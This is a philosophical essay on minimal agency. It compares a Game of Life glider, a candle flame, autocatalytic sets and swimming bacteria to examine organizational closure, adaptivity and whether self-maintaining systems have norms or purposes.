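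The related objection that the glider isn't precarious is only partly right. The on squares depend heavily on one another, since one left by itself turns off at the next step. Turning off any of the five squares in the starting position ends the glider, and turning off the middle square of the bottom row leaves the whole board empty two steps later. The glider is more like a cell than an arch in that it emerges from a substrate, the grid, into which it can dissolve. Beer and colleagues call it systemically precarious for this reason.

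But the grid and the rule need no upkeep, and an undisturbed glider does not wear out. Although the glider is precarious within the game, it does not undergo the constant decay that makes maintenance necessary in a physical organism.

The strongest reason to deny that the glider is an agent is that it doesn't regulate anything. In Di Paolo's view, self-production without adaptivity distinguishes only between surviving and breaking up, not between better and worse ways of surviving. Beer replies that even the glider's dynamics make finer distinctions. The disturbances it survives fall into six classes according to how they change its form, and its form affects what it can survive next. In its wedge form, for example, the glider can withstand more than three times as many surroundings as in its rocket form. Beer thinks these differences implicitly amount to different valuations of the glider's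 situation, and he doubts the theory needs a separate process of adaptivity.

His figures show that some forms are safer than others, but regulation would require the glider to change to a safer form when it is in danger. Normally it alternates between wedge and rocket at every step, whatever is approaching. Some surroundings keep it a wedge for an extra step, but the analysis doesn't show that this happens because the extra step would protect it.

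Beer and colleagues add that the glider's long-term survival also depends on a second ring of squares, which cannot affect it until the following step. They argue that a system can be adaptive without directly sensing the limits of its viability, as long as it can respond to a proxy for them. This is surely true of organisms, which cannot detect death itself. But the glider does not use the first ring as a proxy for danger. When the stray square appeared there, the glider neither turned away nor made itself less vulnerable. It never adjusts how its surroundings affect it in order to keep itself going, so it fails Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry.

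A more elaborate pattern might do better. A commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post describes a hypothetical machine surrounded by a wall. A glider from any direction would make the wall collapse predictably, and the collapse would trigger machinery inside to rebuild it. Unlike a glider, this machine would respond to damage by restoring its wall. The commenter expects the repair to be so slow that a second glider could destroy the machine even if it arrived a million steps after the first.

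## A candle flame and a living cell: what organizational closure requires

A glider in the Game of Life can cross an empty board forever, but a candle flame goes out without a constant supply of fuel and air. The flame helps maintain that supply. Its heat melts the wax around the wick, and the wick draws the liquid up. Near the top the wax turns to vapour, which burns and gives off more heat. The hot gases rise and draw in fresh air from below. The gas in the flame is completely replaced in well under a second, yet the flame can last for hours.

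A candle flame also recovers from small disturbances. If a draught bends it, it soon straightens, though a strong puff will put it out. In Flint's terms, the steady flame is a target set with a modest basin of attraction. Trick birthday candles have a much larger basin because their wicks contain magnesium powder. After someone blows out the flame, a glowing ember in the wick ignites the magnesium, which relights the wax vapour.

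A candle flame converges, is precarious, and helps to keep itself going through its own activity. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that persistence and recovery are too permissive as a test for agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show them. Autonomy theorists use a further criterion to distinguish the cell from the flame, organizational closure, which is the mutual dependence of a system's constraints.

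### When something counts as a constraint

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, divide what goes on in a living system into processes and constraints. A process turns one thing, A, into another, B. Something else, C, is a constraint on that process at a timescale τ, roughly the time the process takes, if it meets two conditions:

1. C makes a difference to how A becomes B at that timescale.
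2. The features of C that make the difference stay the same throughout.

Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse. The vessels have the same shape after blood has circled the body as before, although new vessels may grow over a longer period.

An enzyme binds to the molecules it works on but returns to its original state when the reaction ends. If an enzyme completes 100 reactions per second, and half of the enzyme molecules in a cell break down each day, the chance that a given molecule will break down during any one reaction is about one in 12 million, so it is effectively unchanged by that reaction. After ten days without replacements, however, only about one molecule in a thousand would be left. Over a hundredth of a second, the enzyme is therefore a constraint on the reaction, but over days the cell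 has to keep making it.

The wick of a candle is similar. If the candle burns down by 2.5 cm an hour, the wick loses less than a hundredth of a millimetre per second. Over a few seconds the wick is a constraint on the rising wax, but over a night it burns away. The wax rising through it is fuel, not a constraint, because burning uses it up.

A constraint channels the matter and energy in a process but does not supply them. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which seems to give energy to the blood. They say the energy comes from chemicals in the muscle cells, and each beat uses up some of these chemicals. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs that energy into pumping and is unchanged by the beat. Similarly, an enzyme usually speeds up a reaction that could have happened anyway. If half of a substance would take 1,000 years to react by itself,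 an enzyme that makes the reaction a billion times faster cuts this to about half a minute.

### When constraints depend on one another

A constraint C₁ *depends* on another constraint, C₂, if C₂ constrains a process that produces C₁ or the features C₁ needs for its role. For example, a ribosome builds an enzyme by joining amino acids in the order that messenger RNA specifies. This uses up the amino acids but leaves the ribosome and the RNA intact, so the enzyme depends on both the ribosome and the RNA.

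Two constraints can act on successive steps of the same process without achieving organizational closure. A mill turns grain into flour and an oven turns dough into bread, so the baking depends on the milling. But the oven itself does not depend on the mill, because the mill does not build or repair it.

A set of constraints is closed if it meets three conditions:

1. Every constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other.
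2. Every constraint in the set has at least one other that depends on it.
3. The set cannot be split into two closed sets.

"Directly" means, roughly, that no later process is needed to complete the effect. Messenger RNA determines the order of a protein's amino acids, but other proteins may then help it reach its working shape. The shape depends directly on those other proteins and only indirectly on the RNA. This requirement is meant to exclude looser partnerships, such as a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Everybody in the group relies on everybody else, but the hunters' catch nourishes no one until the cooks have prepared it, so Montévil and Mossio don't count the group as a single closed system.

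Closed sets of constraints include both fast and slow ones. An enzyme can act in a hundredth of a second, but a ribosome takes much longer to build it. The reverse also occurs, as when cells make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase in less time than the process it constrains, the hardening of bone. Montévil and Mossio hold that a closed set must include both arrangements. If the timescales only got longer from one constraint to the next, they could not return to their starting value at the end of the loop.

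### The candle and the cell as diagrams

In the dependence lines below, an arrow from X to Y means X depends on Y for its production or repair. In the flow lines, arrows show where matter and energy go. An asterisk marks every arrow that leaves the system. The candle diagram provisionally shows the flame as a constraint.

```
Candle
  Dependence:  flame → wick → candle maker *
  Flow:        wax, oxygen → flame → heat, waste gases *

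Bacterium in a flask of nutrients
  Dependence:  enzyme → ribosome → membrane → enzyme
               all three → flask *
  Flow:        nutrients → bacterium → heat, waste *
```

The enzyme in this example makes lipids, the main ingredient of the membrane. The membrane keeps the raw materials for ribosomes concentrated enough for the cell to build more ribosomes, and the ribosomes build the enzyme. A real bacterium has far more constraints, but these three form a closed loop. They also depend on the flask, which holds the nutrients in place, but the flask is outside the closed set because the bacterium does nothing to make or mend it. The candle has no such loop, because its flame depends on a wick that was put there by whoever made the candle.

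Disabling a part shows the same difference between a candle and a cell. If somebody blows out the flame, the wick can lie in a drawer for decades. Some antibiotics block a bacterium's ribosomes, so the cell can't replace enzymes as they break down and eventually can't maintain its membrane.

Matter and energy flow through a living cell much as they do through a candle flame, and the cell needs this flow to maintain itself. Its enzymes and membranes decay, and rebuilding them takes raw materials and energy and gives off heat and waste. A bacterium sealed off from all exchange would use up its fuel, its chemistry would run down to equilibrium, and its constraints would have nothing left to channel. Closure concerns where the constraints come from, so a system can be closed in this sense while matter and energy pass through it, as Piaget had already argued.

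Montévil and Mossio also draw on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who compared cells with engines. Hot gas released into a room spreads out, but in a cylinder it pushes a piston and does work. The engine uses none of this work to make cylinders, whereas a cell makes its own constraints using some of the work they make possible.

### The rim of the candle

A real candle is harder to exclude than the diagram suggests. The flame melts the wax in the middle, while the air it draws in cools the outside and leaves a solid rim that holds the melted wax near the wick. If the rim gives way, the wax runs down the side and the flame may go out for lack of fuel. If the flame is a constraint, it and the rim form a closed loop in which each helps maintain the other, although the loop does not produce the wick.

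Whether the flame is a constraint depends on the second condition in the definition. The flame heats the wax and stays hot only because burning replaces the heat it loses. In a footnote, Montévil and Mossio say that a constraint may not transfer energy to the process it acts on, even if another process makes up the loss. By this rule, the flame's heat is an input and the loop disappears. The candle then resembles the water cycle, which they also exclude. Seas, clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, but in their view none constrains the others.

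Autonomy theorists have not always defined organizational closure strictly enough to exclude a candle flame. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) used the term for any circle of cause and effect between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale events that sustain it, so they counted a candle flame as closed. The burning wax vapour produces the flame, and the flame keeps the vapour hot enough to burn.

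They also distinguished the flame from the cell by what they call *organizational differentiation*. All the chemicals in a flame contribute to one pattern, which maintains itself in one way. A cell makes distinct structures that contribute in different ways. Its membrane keeps molecules in, for example, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins. But the candle's rim is also a distinct structure, and it does something for the flame that the flame can't do for itself. The stricter 2015 definition deals with the rim better, if one accepts the footnote. The bacterium is closed on either reading of "constraint", so the contrast between a cell and a candle doesn't depend only on the footnote.

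### How a part gets a function

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its main function. Philosophers have mostly explained this difference in one of two ways. Some say a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the whole system. Mossio and colleagues object that this definition is too broad, since small-scale air movements in a hurricane also contribute to the whole storm, yet nobody says they have functions. Others say a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of the same kind. On that view, stating a part's function does not describe what the part does for the organism today.

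Mossio and colleagues try to combine the strengths of the two views. On their account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the system's organization, that organization produces and maintains the part, and the system is organizationally differentiated. The heart qualifies because the body would die without its pumping, and the heart would die too. The pumping therefore helps explain why the heart is still there, without appealing to a designer or to evolutionary history.

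On this account, the bacterium's enzyme, ribosome and membrane have functions because each helps maintain an organization that maintains it. The flask has no function for the bacterium. Mossio and colleagues call such things *useful*, and their examples are oxygen, food and gravity, which an organism needs but does not produce. The wick is not useful to the flame in this sense, because they reserve the term for things that help a differentiated system and deny that a flame is one. Any function the wick has comes from the people who make and use candles.

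A part can have a function without being essential to survival. Blind people survive, but losing their sight forces them into what Mossio and colleagues call a different "regime of self-maintenance", with other ways of finding food and getting around. A part can also acquire secondary functions. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but it may also have the secondary function of holding up glasses. Even the heart's thumping may have a secondary function, since doctors can use it to make a diagnosis that keeps the patient, and so the heart, alive. These cases fit the theory less well, because the nose benefits only slightly and indirectly from supporting glasses.

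Mossio and colleagues derive norms from the same circle. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, they treat the conditions for a system's existence as the norms for its activity. The theory of functions extends these norms to the system's parts, so a heart that pumps too weakly is failing by the standard of the body it helps sustain.

Under the looser version of closure, however, Mossio and colleagues count the flame as closed. They say that closure is enough for norms and that only functions also require differentiation. It follows that a flame that sputters in a draught is failing by its own standard, even though nothing in it has a function, which few people would accept. The 2015 definition avoids this by denying that the flame is closed. But even autonomy theorists haven't settled the matter. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) describe it as controversial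 whether systems of this kind have a simpler form of self-determination.

### Three catalysts in a flask

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, describes a set of three catalysts in which A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set is autocatalytic because it promotes its own production, but he denies that it has any purpose.

García-Valdecasas uses this example to challenge autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela had denied that autocatalytic sets are autopoietic because a container, not the reactions themselves, determines where the reactions take place. García-Valdecasas replies that insisting on a physical boundary seems arbitrary, since Varela wanted to define living things by their organization, not their materials. This reply is weak because producing a boundary can be part of a system's organization, whatever the boundary is made of.

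The example is a bigger problem for closure of constraints, which doesn't require a boundary. Each catalyst changes the speed of a reaction without being used up, so each is a constraint. The dependences form the loop A → C → B → A, which cannot be split. The set therefore seems to meet every condition in the 2015 definition. Such sets also exist in the laboratory, where chemists have made pairs of RNA molecules in which each molecule joins two shorter pieces to form the other.

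Mossio and colleagues have a partial answer. They say that a catalyst that only makes copies of itself has no function, because every copy contributes in the same way. If some of the catalysts began to make a membrane that kept the raw materials concentrated, both the catalysts and the membrane would have functions. The set of A, B and C falls between these cases. It contains three kinds of molecule with three different products, but no distinct structures in particular places, which differentiation requires. The lack of such structures may be enough to deny A a function, but the set could still be closed, because Montévil and Mossio's conditions for closure do not include differentiation.

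The theorists could also accept that the set is closed. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure occurs outside biology, and say that a closed system need not be an organism. Mossio and Bich consider closure beyond the biological realm "highly unlikely". That may be true in nature, but the RNA pairs suggest that a laboratory can produce closure.

Even if the catalysts in the flask achieve closure, the flask is not an agent, because they do nothing to regulate their exchanges with their surroundings. But if closure is the source of norms, these few dissolved chemicals would have norms of their own, which is hard to accept.

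One of García-Valdecasas's separate objections to closure of constraints is that the theory doesn't identify who benefits from the mutual support. In the autocatalytic set, each new molecule of A is distinct from the earlier ones, so no molecule benefits, and he regards the "set" as a mere abstraction. But this argument would also count against the cell, which replaces its molecules too. If the cell can benefit because its organization lasts, the same might be true of the catalysts.

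His other objection, that a network of constraints may not amount to an individual, is stronger. If somebody pours half the catalysts into a second flask, nothing about the reactions determines whether there are now two sets or one set in two places. McMullin's test for autopoiesis is whether a system could stay separate from an identical network beside it, and it reveals the same weakness.

García-Valdecasas thinks that a true individual needs a higher-order constraint that holds the network together. He favours teleodynamics, in which self-organizing processes limit one another, which keeps each from destroying the conditions it depends on. The candle illustrates the danger, since the faster it burns, the sooner it runs out of wax. But if the network produces and repairs the higher-order constraint, that constraint is one more member of the closed set, and otherwise the system's unity depends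 on something outside it. A cell's membrane already does much to hold the network together, and Montévil and Mossio's theory already includes it.

### Whether closure comes in degrees

Montévil and Mossio define closure so that a set of constraints is either closed or not. This is awkward when organisms depend on one another. Aphids need the bacteria inside their cells to make certain amino acids, and those bacteria cannot live anywhere else. Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints, which here may include both the insect and the bacteria. Taken strictly, this rule would imply that neither is closed by itself.

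They therefore add a measure that does come in degrees, the *tendency to closure*. Suppose that two neighbouring cells rely on each other. Each contains 100 dependences, and the two share another four. An observer counts the dependences within a small region that starts inside one cell and expands. The count climbs to 100 as the region fills the first cell, stays level across the gap, and climbs again in the second cell. The four shared dependences are added once the region is large enough to include them. The places where the count stops climbing mark the edges of the cells, even though the cells depend on each other.

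Montévil and Mossio conjecture that the tendency to closure is stronger in a single-celled organism with a nucleus than in one cell of an animal, and stronger in a bacterium than in a biofilm, a layer of bacteria living together. They call the method preliminary, and their example is invented. Still, the method suggests a better answer to the case of the catalysts than denying that they are closed. In a well-stirred flask, the count would presumably rise evenly until the region reached the glass, so the catalysts may form a closed set, but there is no individual among them for the norms to belong to.

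López-Díaz and Gershenson reject the all-or-nothing approach to agency. They start with a diagram of a full organization and delete relations from it to produce a range of weaker organizations. These do not form a single scale, because when two systems lack different relations, neither ranks above the other. The vesicles that kept their ATP level steady and the vesicles that made their own membrane are consistent with this, since each kind lacked the other's ability.

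### What a closure diagram represents

The loop from enzyme to ribosome to membrane leaves out nearly everything in a bacterium. Montévil and Mossio admit that their diagrams are too schematic to capture the complexity of real organisms. They call a full account of an organism's mutually dependent constraints a "theoretical horizon", since researchers rarely have one. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that an abstract diagram of closure does not show that any particular system is organized that way. To show that, researchers have to intervene in the system and follow it over time.

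Whether a system counts as closed can also depend on which parts are included in the diagram. With only the wick included, the candle's arrows led out of the system, but adding the rim produced a loop. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected more generally that closure of constraints is too liberal, because it applies to many simple systems that nobody would call alive.

One way to defend the theory is to treat it as a guide to building models instead of a definition of life. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model cannot be general, realistic and precise at once. Closure of constraints gives up precision, since it covers every organism but does not predict what any of them will do. On this view, a few strange counterexamples do little harm, and the theory should be judged by whether it helps biologists design and interpret experiments.

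This is a reasonable defence of closure as a tool for biology, but it doesn't help the self-maintenance criterion much. That criterion requires closure to be a fact about the system, because closure is supposed to explain how a norm can belong to the system and not to an observer. If closure were only a convenient way to model a bacterium, the bacterium's norms would depend on the modeller's purposes, just as the right place for the vase depends on the robot's owner. The interventions that López-Díaz and Gershenson call for offer a firmer basis, because their results don't depend on how anyone draws the diagram. A wick lasts without the flame, but a bacterium without ribosomes can't replace its enzymes as they degrade.

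## A swimming bacterium: acting for its own survival

A bacterium in a flask of nutrients can keep rebuilding its enzymes, ribosomes and membrane wherever it floats. In a pond or an intestine, food comes in patches, and a cell that stays in a poor spot will run out of raw materials even if its parts maintain one another well. Many bacteria can swim to a better spot by *chemotaxis*, which is movement towards some chemicals (attractants) and away from others (repellents). Theorists of agency often use chemotaxis as their simplest clear example of an organism acting for itself.

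### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

The best-studied swimmer is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight line, called a *run*. When flagella switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles*, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

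The cell cannot aim at food. It can only adjust how soon it tumbles, which it does in three steps:

1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane and make them less active.
2. Active receptors normally lead the cell to produce a signal, a modified form of a protein called CheY, that switches the flagella to clockwise. With less of this signal, the cell keeps running.
3. Over the next few seconds, an enzyme attaches small chemical tags to the receptors. The tags restore the receptors' usual activity even though the attractant is still there, so the cell goes back to tumbling at its normal rate.

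The amount of bound attractant depends on the current concentration, while the number of tags depends on the concentration a few seconds ago. If the cell is swimming towards the source, it has too few tags for the current concentration, and the runs stay long. If it is swimming away, it has too many, and it soon tumbles. Biologists call this resetting of the tags *sensory adaptation*, and it lets the cell climb a gradient whether the concentration is very low or very high.

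In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria make this comparison over time, not between their front and back ends. The researchers suddenly mixed swimming cells into a stronger solution of attractant. The concentration was the same on all sides of each cell, but the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming towards a source.

A small difference in the length of runs is enough to move a bacterium towards the source. Suppose a bacterium swims along a line at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. Each run is equally likely to go towards the source or away from it, but runs towards it last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second. The bacterium gains 30 micrometres on each run towards the source and loses 20 on each run away, for an average gain of 5 micrometres per run. After 20 runs, bacteria are on average 100 micrometres closer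 to the source, though about 13% are further away than when they started. After 200 runs, only about one in 500 is further away.

The bacterium therefore meets the convergence criterion, but only probabilistically. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, remark that chemotaxis is hard to recognize in the path of a single *E. coli* and becomes clear only in a whole population. The cell also has no map of the gradient. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has access only to a single intensity that rises and falls as its flagella turn, not to its own movement through space.

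### What the bacterium changes

Barandiaran and colleagues express modulation as Δp = H(S), where a system's own state, S, changes p, one of the conditions that govern its interaction with its surroundings. For a swimming bacterium, S includes the receptors and internal chemistry, and p is the direction in which the flagella turn. While p stays the same, the cell meets whatever lies ahead of it. When S causes p to switch, the cell tumbles and then swims into different water.

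This description depends on treating the flagella's direction as a condition of the interaction. A modeller could equally include it in S as another variable, with no need for a separate equation. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a modulation is a potential problem for their formal account. They reply that some constraints, such as the edge of the cliff from which a diver jumps, cannot be rewritten as ordinary variables. This reply probably does not cover flagella, since biologists routinely model their direction as a variable. The better evidence for an asymmetry is that the cell has physical machinery that repeatedly changes which water surrounds it, while the water has no comparable machinery for changing which cells it surrounds.

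Barandiaran and colleagues test five examples against their three conditions for agency, and only the bacterium meets all three. Its metabolism makes it an individual, it is the source of its movements, and it regulates them in a way tied to its own upkeep. However, the bacterium in their table is one whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, and the three steps above do not include metabolism.

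### Better and worse for a cell that is still alive

Regulation matters because self-production alone is all or nothing. Suppose one bacterium is in rich broth and another has drifted into water where it will starve within a day. Both are making their own parts, so both are equally autopoietic. The definition gives no reason to say that the second is worse off until it dies, and then there is no longer a cell that could count as having failed.

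*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) fills this gap with adaptivity. When an adaptive system comes close enough to the edge of its viability set, it responds differently to changes that move it towards the edge and changes that move it away, and it tends to turn the first kind into the second. Conditions can therefore be better or worse for a system that is still well within its limits. Two cells with the same energy reserves may be in different situations if one is losing energy and the other is gaining it.

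An adaptive system needs time to respond before a disturbance destroys it. A soap bubble has no such time, because the touch that disturbs it also bursts it. A bacterium can live on its reserves for a while, which gives it time to swim elsewhere. Di Paolo divides an action into distinct phases: sensing a harmful tendency, responding to it, overcoming it, and switching the response off. Chemotaxis fits this description well. When the concentration of attractant falls, the cell tumbles sooner, finds a better direction by chance, and then returns to its normal tumbling.

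This comparison assumes that a falling concentration of attractant is bad for the cell. *E. coli*'s receptors respond to certain molecules outside the cell, but its viability depends on conditions inside it.

### Attraction to a useless chemical

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* was not attracted to some chemicals it readily consumes, but was attracted to others it could not consume at all. Attractants with similar molecular structures competed with one another and dissimilar ones did not, as expected if similar molecules share a receptor. Adler also found mutants that could still consume a chemical but no longer swam towards it. He concluded that the bacteria respond to the attractants themselves, not to any benefit they get from them.

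One such attractant is methylaspartate, a close relative of the amino acid aspartate. *E. coli* can use aspartate as a nutrient, but not methylaspartate. Both bind to the same receptor, so the cell swims towards either one. Researchers often use methylaspartate in experiments because the cells follow it without using it up.

The two criteria give different results for a cell that gathers with others around a source of methylaspartate and starves there. If the target set is a high concentration of whatever binds to the receptor, the cell has succeeded, but under the self-maintenance criterion it has made a fatal mistake. The second result seems more natural and fits one of the requirements for a norm, that the system must be able to fail.

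But the case also gives a reason to doubt that the bacterium is an agent. If Adler was right, the receptors and flagella of a starving cell follow the same rule as those of a well-fed one. They would then be a fixed controller like the thermostat, which is not an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition.

One could reply that the cell's metabolism affects its swimming more slowly. Metabolism builds the receptors and flagella, and *E. coli* makes few flagella when glucose is plentiful. Adler's conclusion covers only the seconds between sensing and tumbling, whereas the cell adjusts how many receptors and flagella it builds over hours. This is a reasonable defence of *E. coli* as an agent, but it makes the individual turn towards an attractant a poor example of agency, because the whole-cell regulation does not take place during the turn.

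Later experiments support a stronger reply. Adler had found that *E. coli* was not attracted to glycerol, which it consumes, but in 1997 Igor Zhulin and colleagues found that glycerol did attract it at similar concentrations. *E. coli*'s movement towards oxygen also depends on its ability to use the oxygen. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, metabolism seems to control movement most of the time. Molecules that resemble nutrients but that it cannot consume do not attract it, and blocking its use of one nutrient removes its attraction to that nutrient but not to others.

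Still, attraction and benefit do not always coincide. According to AZoLifeSciences' *How Microbes Use Opposing Signals To Catch Moving Nutrients* (2026), *E. coli* may be repelled by compounds it can metabolize, and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may even swim towards harmful substances. A response only has to help often enough for natural selection to favour it, so a well-adapted cell can still swim the wrong way in particular cases.

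### A cell that steers by its own metabolism

Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much a cell could do if its metabolism controlled its swimming directly, with no receptors at all. Goldstein and Soyer (2007), in *Chemotaxis mediated by non-adaptive dynamics*, had studied chemotaxis without sensory adaptation, and they speculated that a by-product of metabolism might control tumbling by itself. Egbert and colleagues built a simulation of such a cell, with an extremely simple metabolism:

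material + energy source → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up this reaction and so increases its own production. It also breaks down steadily, so without supplies it runs out. The more catalyst a simulated bacterium contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it hardly moves, while a hungry one makes long runs in random directions until it comes across somewhere better. This strategy, *selective stopping*, is simpler than *E. coli*'s because it needs no memory of past concentrations.

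Each simulation began with 100 bacteria spread evenly over a square 200 units wide. In the basic experiment there was one source of material and energy, and the bacteria gathered around it. The other experiments changed the surroundings:

- **Food everywhere.** The researchers kept the original source but added a second pair of usable resources at a uniform concentration across the square. The bacteria no longer gathered at the source, because they had enough to stop wherever they were.
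- **A blocked nutrient.** Bacteria gathered at two sources of different nutrients. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that made one of the nutrients unusable. The bacteria left that source but continued to gather at the other.
- **A poison.** With food spread evenly, the researchers added a gradient of a chemical that interfered with metabolism. The bacteria moved away from the areas where it was concentrated, although they had no means of detecting it except its effect on them.
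- **A missing ingredient.** Bacteria could use the food on the right of the square only after they had picked up another compound from a strip on the left. The food attracted those that had been to the strip and not the others.
- **Several influences at once.** One resource increased along the width of the square and another along its height, and there was a patch of poison as well. After 50 trials, the 5,000 bacteria had not simply gone to where either resource was highest. They had gathered where the combined effect of the three chemicals allowed their metabolism to run well enough.

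The first three of these results match findings that Gladys Alexandre and Zhulin had reported in real bacteria. They also show how a cell can respond sensibly to something that neither it nor its ancestors have encountered. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell that steers by its metabolism would avoid either one alone and stay where it found both, whereas a cell that relies on receptors would need special machinery to do the same.

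| What the cell meets | Steering by receptors only | Steering by metabolism only |
|---|---|---|
| A nutrient that its receptors can bind | Approaches | Gathers there |
| A useless lookalike of that nutrient | Approaches | Does not respond |
| The nutrient, when the cell cannot process it | Approaches | Does not respond |
| A new poison that no receptor binds | Does not respond | Leaves once its metabolism slows |

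Egbert and colleagues did not simulate a bacterium with receptors for comparison, so the middle column is based on how receptors work, not on their results. They also chose the chemical constants by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they were interested in, and they say that the results should be tested with other values. The model is evidence that a very simple metabolism can guide a cell, but not that any real cell works this way. Some evidence suggests that real cells could work this way. *E. coli* can still perform chemotaxis without most of its usual signalling pathway, and fumarate, an ordinary product of its metabolism, acts directly on the flagella's switch and makes tumbling more likely.

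The simulated cell maintains very little. The programmers gave it a membrane and flagella that never wear out, and swimming uses no energy. Egbert and colleagues describe no point at which a starving cell dies or even stops swimming. In a real bacterium, a failing metabolism eventually stops the flagella too, so a hungry cell has limited time to find food.

They also concede that the self-promoting reaction is not strictly necessary. An ordinary reaction that turned food into some product would produce much of the same behaviour if that product controlled tumbling. Someone who saw only where the bacteria gathered might therefore be unable to tell whether the chemical guiding them was part of a self-maintaining network. The self-maintenance criterion depends on that difference, so an observer applying it also has to look inside the cell.

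Metabolism isn't always the better guide. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of the two strategies and found that each failed to prolong survival under some conditions. A mixture might help because a cell that steers only by its metabolism cannot respond to a poison until the poison has begun to harm it, while a receptor may detect the poison at a harmless concentration. Egbert found that a simple switch between the two strategies could be enough to combine them.

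Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo's follow-up paper, *Behavioral metabolution*, extends the idea to evolution. If a bacterium comes across a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway, its metabolism speeds up and it stays near the compound. The bacterium is responding to the compound's effect on its own metabolism, so this response to the new compound doesn't have to evolve by natural selection first.

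### The dispute over purpose

Maturana and Varela wanted to keep words like "evaluates" out of biology. On their view, the bacterium's receptors bind a molecule, its flagella keep turning, and the cell ends up near some sugar; any purpose is part of an observer's description of these events.

Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela 2002), published after his death, sets out to restore purpose to biology. It starts from Immanuel Kant's 1790 argument that people cannot make sense of organisms by mechanical causes alone and have to judge them as if they had purposes. Kant left open whether organisms really have them. According to Weber and Varela, most later biologists treated these purposes as only apparent and explained them by natural selection.

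Weber and Varela distinguish two things biologists mean by purpose. One is apparent design, such as the fit between a receptor and a nutrient, which natural selection explains. The other is purpose within the organism, its striving to survive. They argue that this second kind is real and comes from the process by which an organism establishes and maintains its own identity. They accept that organisms are "subjects having purposes", with values that arise in the course of staying alive, and don't try to translate statements about purpose into neutral descriptions of mechanism.

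Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that the facts about self-producing systems do not justify this conclusion. They focus on Thompson's version of it, in which the bacterium is a central example. Sugar is a physical part of the bacterium's surroundings, but it is food only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism. Thompson concludes that the bacterium's own activity gives the sugar a meaning, and that the bacterium is directed towards it.

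Villalobos and Ward's first objection is that a closed loop has no direction. What the bacterium senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses. This loop has no beginning, end or target. An observer can describe it as running from sensing to moving or from moving to sensing, and neither description is more correct. The water outside the cell is just one more link, and nothing about the loop makes the other links aim at it. Villalobos and Ward suggest that people see the loop as aimed at the water because they are in that part of the loop themselves.

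They then argue that the bacterium does not gain a purpose merely by interacting with some features of its surroundings and not others. A candle flame is also selective, since it needs oxygen but does not react with argon, yet nobody thinks that oxygen is valuable to the flame. A chair's fabric responds to a sitter's weight but not to their hair colour. They conclude that if neither a closed loop nor selective interaction produces a purpose by itself, anyone who thinks that the two together do so needs to explain how.

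The argument about the circle is weaker than it looks because it considers only the loop of sensing and moving. The bacterium also needs sugar to exist, but the sugar does not depend on the bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues use this difference to draw the boundary of the system, which puts the sugar outside it regardless of who is observing. This one-way dependence gives the relation between the bacterium and the sugar a direction that a circle lacks.

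The candle example is harder to answer, since a flame depends on oxygen in the same one-sided way. But when oxygen runs low, a flame burns less and does nothing like swimming away from the shortage. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity as one way other theorists have developed the idea, but they set it aside. Their argument therefore succeeds against purpose derived from closure and selective interaction, but largely doesn't address Di Paolo's version.

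### From "keeps it alive" to "ought"

Even adaptivity may not be enough to show that the bacterium *ought* to do anything. A sceptic can accept that the cell's own organization makes sugar necessary, but reply that the cell needs sugar only *if* it is to survive, just as a flame needs oxygen if it is to keep burning. To conclude that the cell ought to do something, one has to add that it ought to survive, and no fact about its chemistry seems to establish that.

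Jonas's point that an organism has to keep doing something to exist is not enough to show that there is something it should do. A river also exists only as long as its water keeps flowing, and nobody thinks a river in a drought is failing to do what it should.

A better reply is that the bacterium's regulation works in one direction. It tends to reverse changes that bring the cell closer to breakdown, but not changes that take it further away. For example, the bacterium moves on when food runs short, but does not seek out shortages when food is plentiful. The way the cell works therefore favours survival. A river has no such bias, so an observer who says that it "should" keep flowing is expressing a preference that has no basis in the river itself.

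One-way correction is only part of what a norm requires. As a sceptic can point out, a thermostat has a bias too, since it warms a cold room and never cools one that has reached 20 °C, but this doesn't mean that the thermostat has anything to gain from the warmth. A norm also requires that the result of the correction keep the corrector in existence. Sugar maintains the bacterium, including the flagella and receptors that brought it there, while a room at 20 °C does nothing to maintain the thermostat.

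This also partly provides the explanation that Villalobos and Ward asked for. Self-production determines which changes threaten the cell, and regulation lets the cell respond to them in ways that can succeed or fail. The vesicle that shrinks when its raw material runs out is in danger, but it isn't attempting anything because it has no regulation. The thermostat does regulate, but since it doesn't produce itself, it can miss its target without being any worse off.

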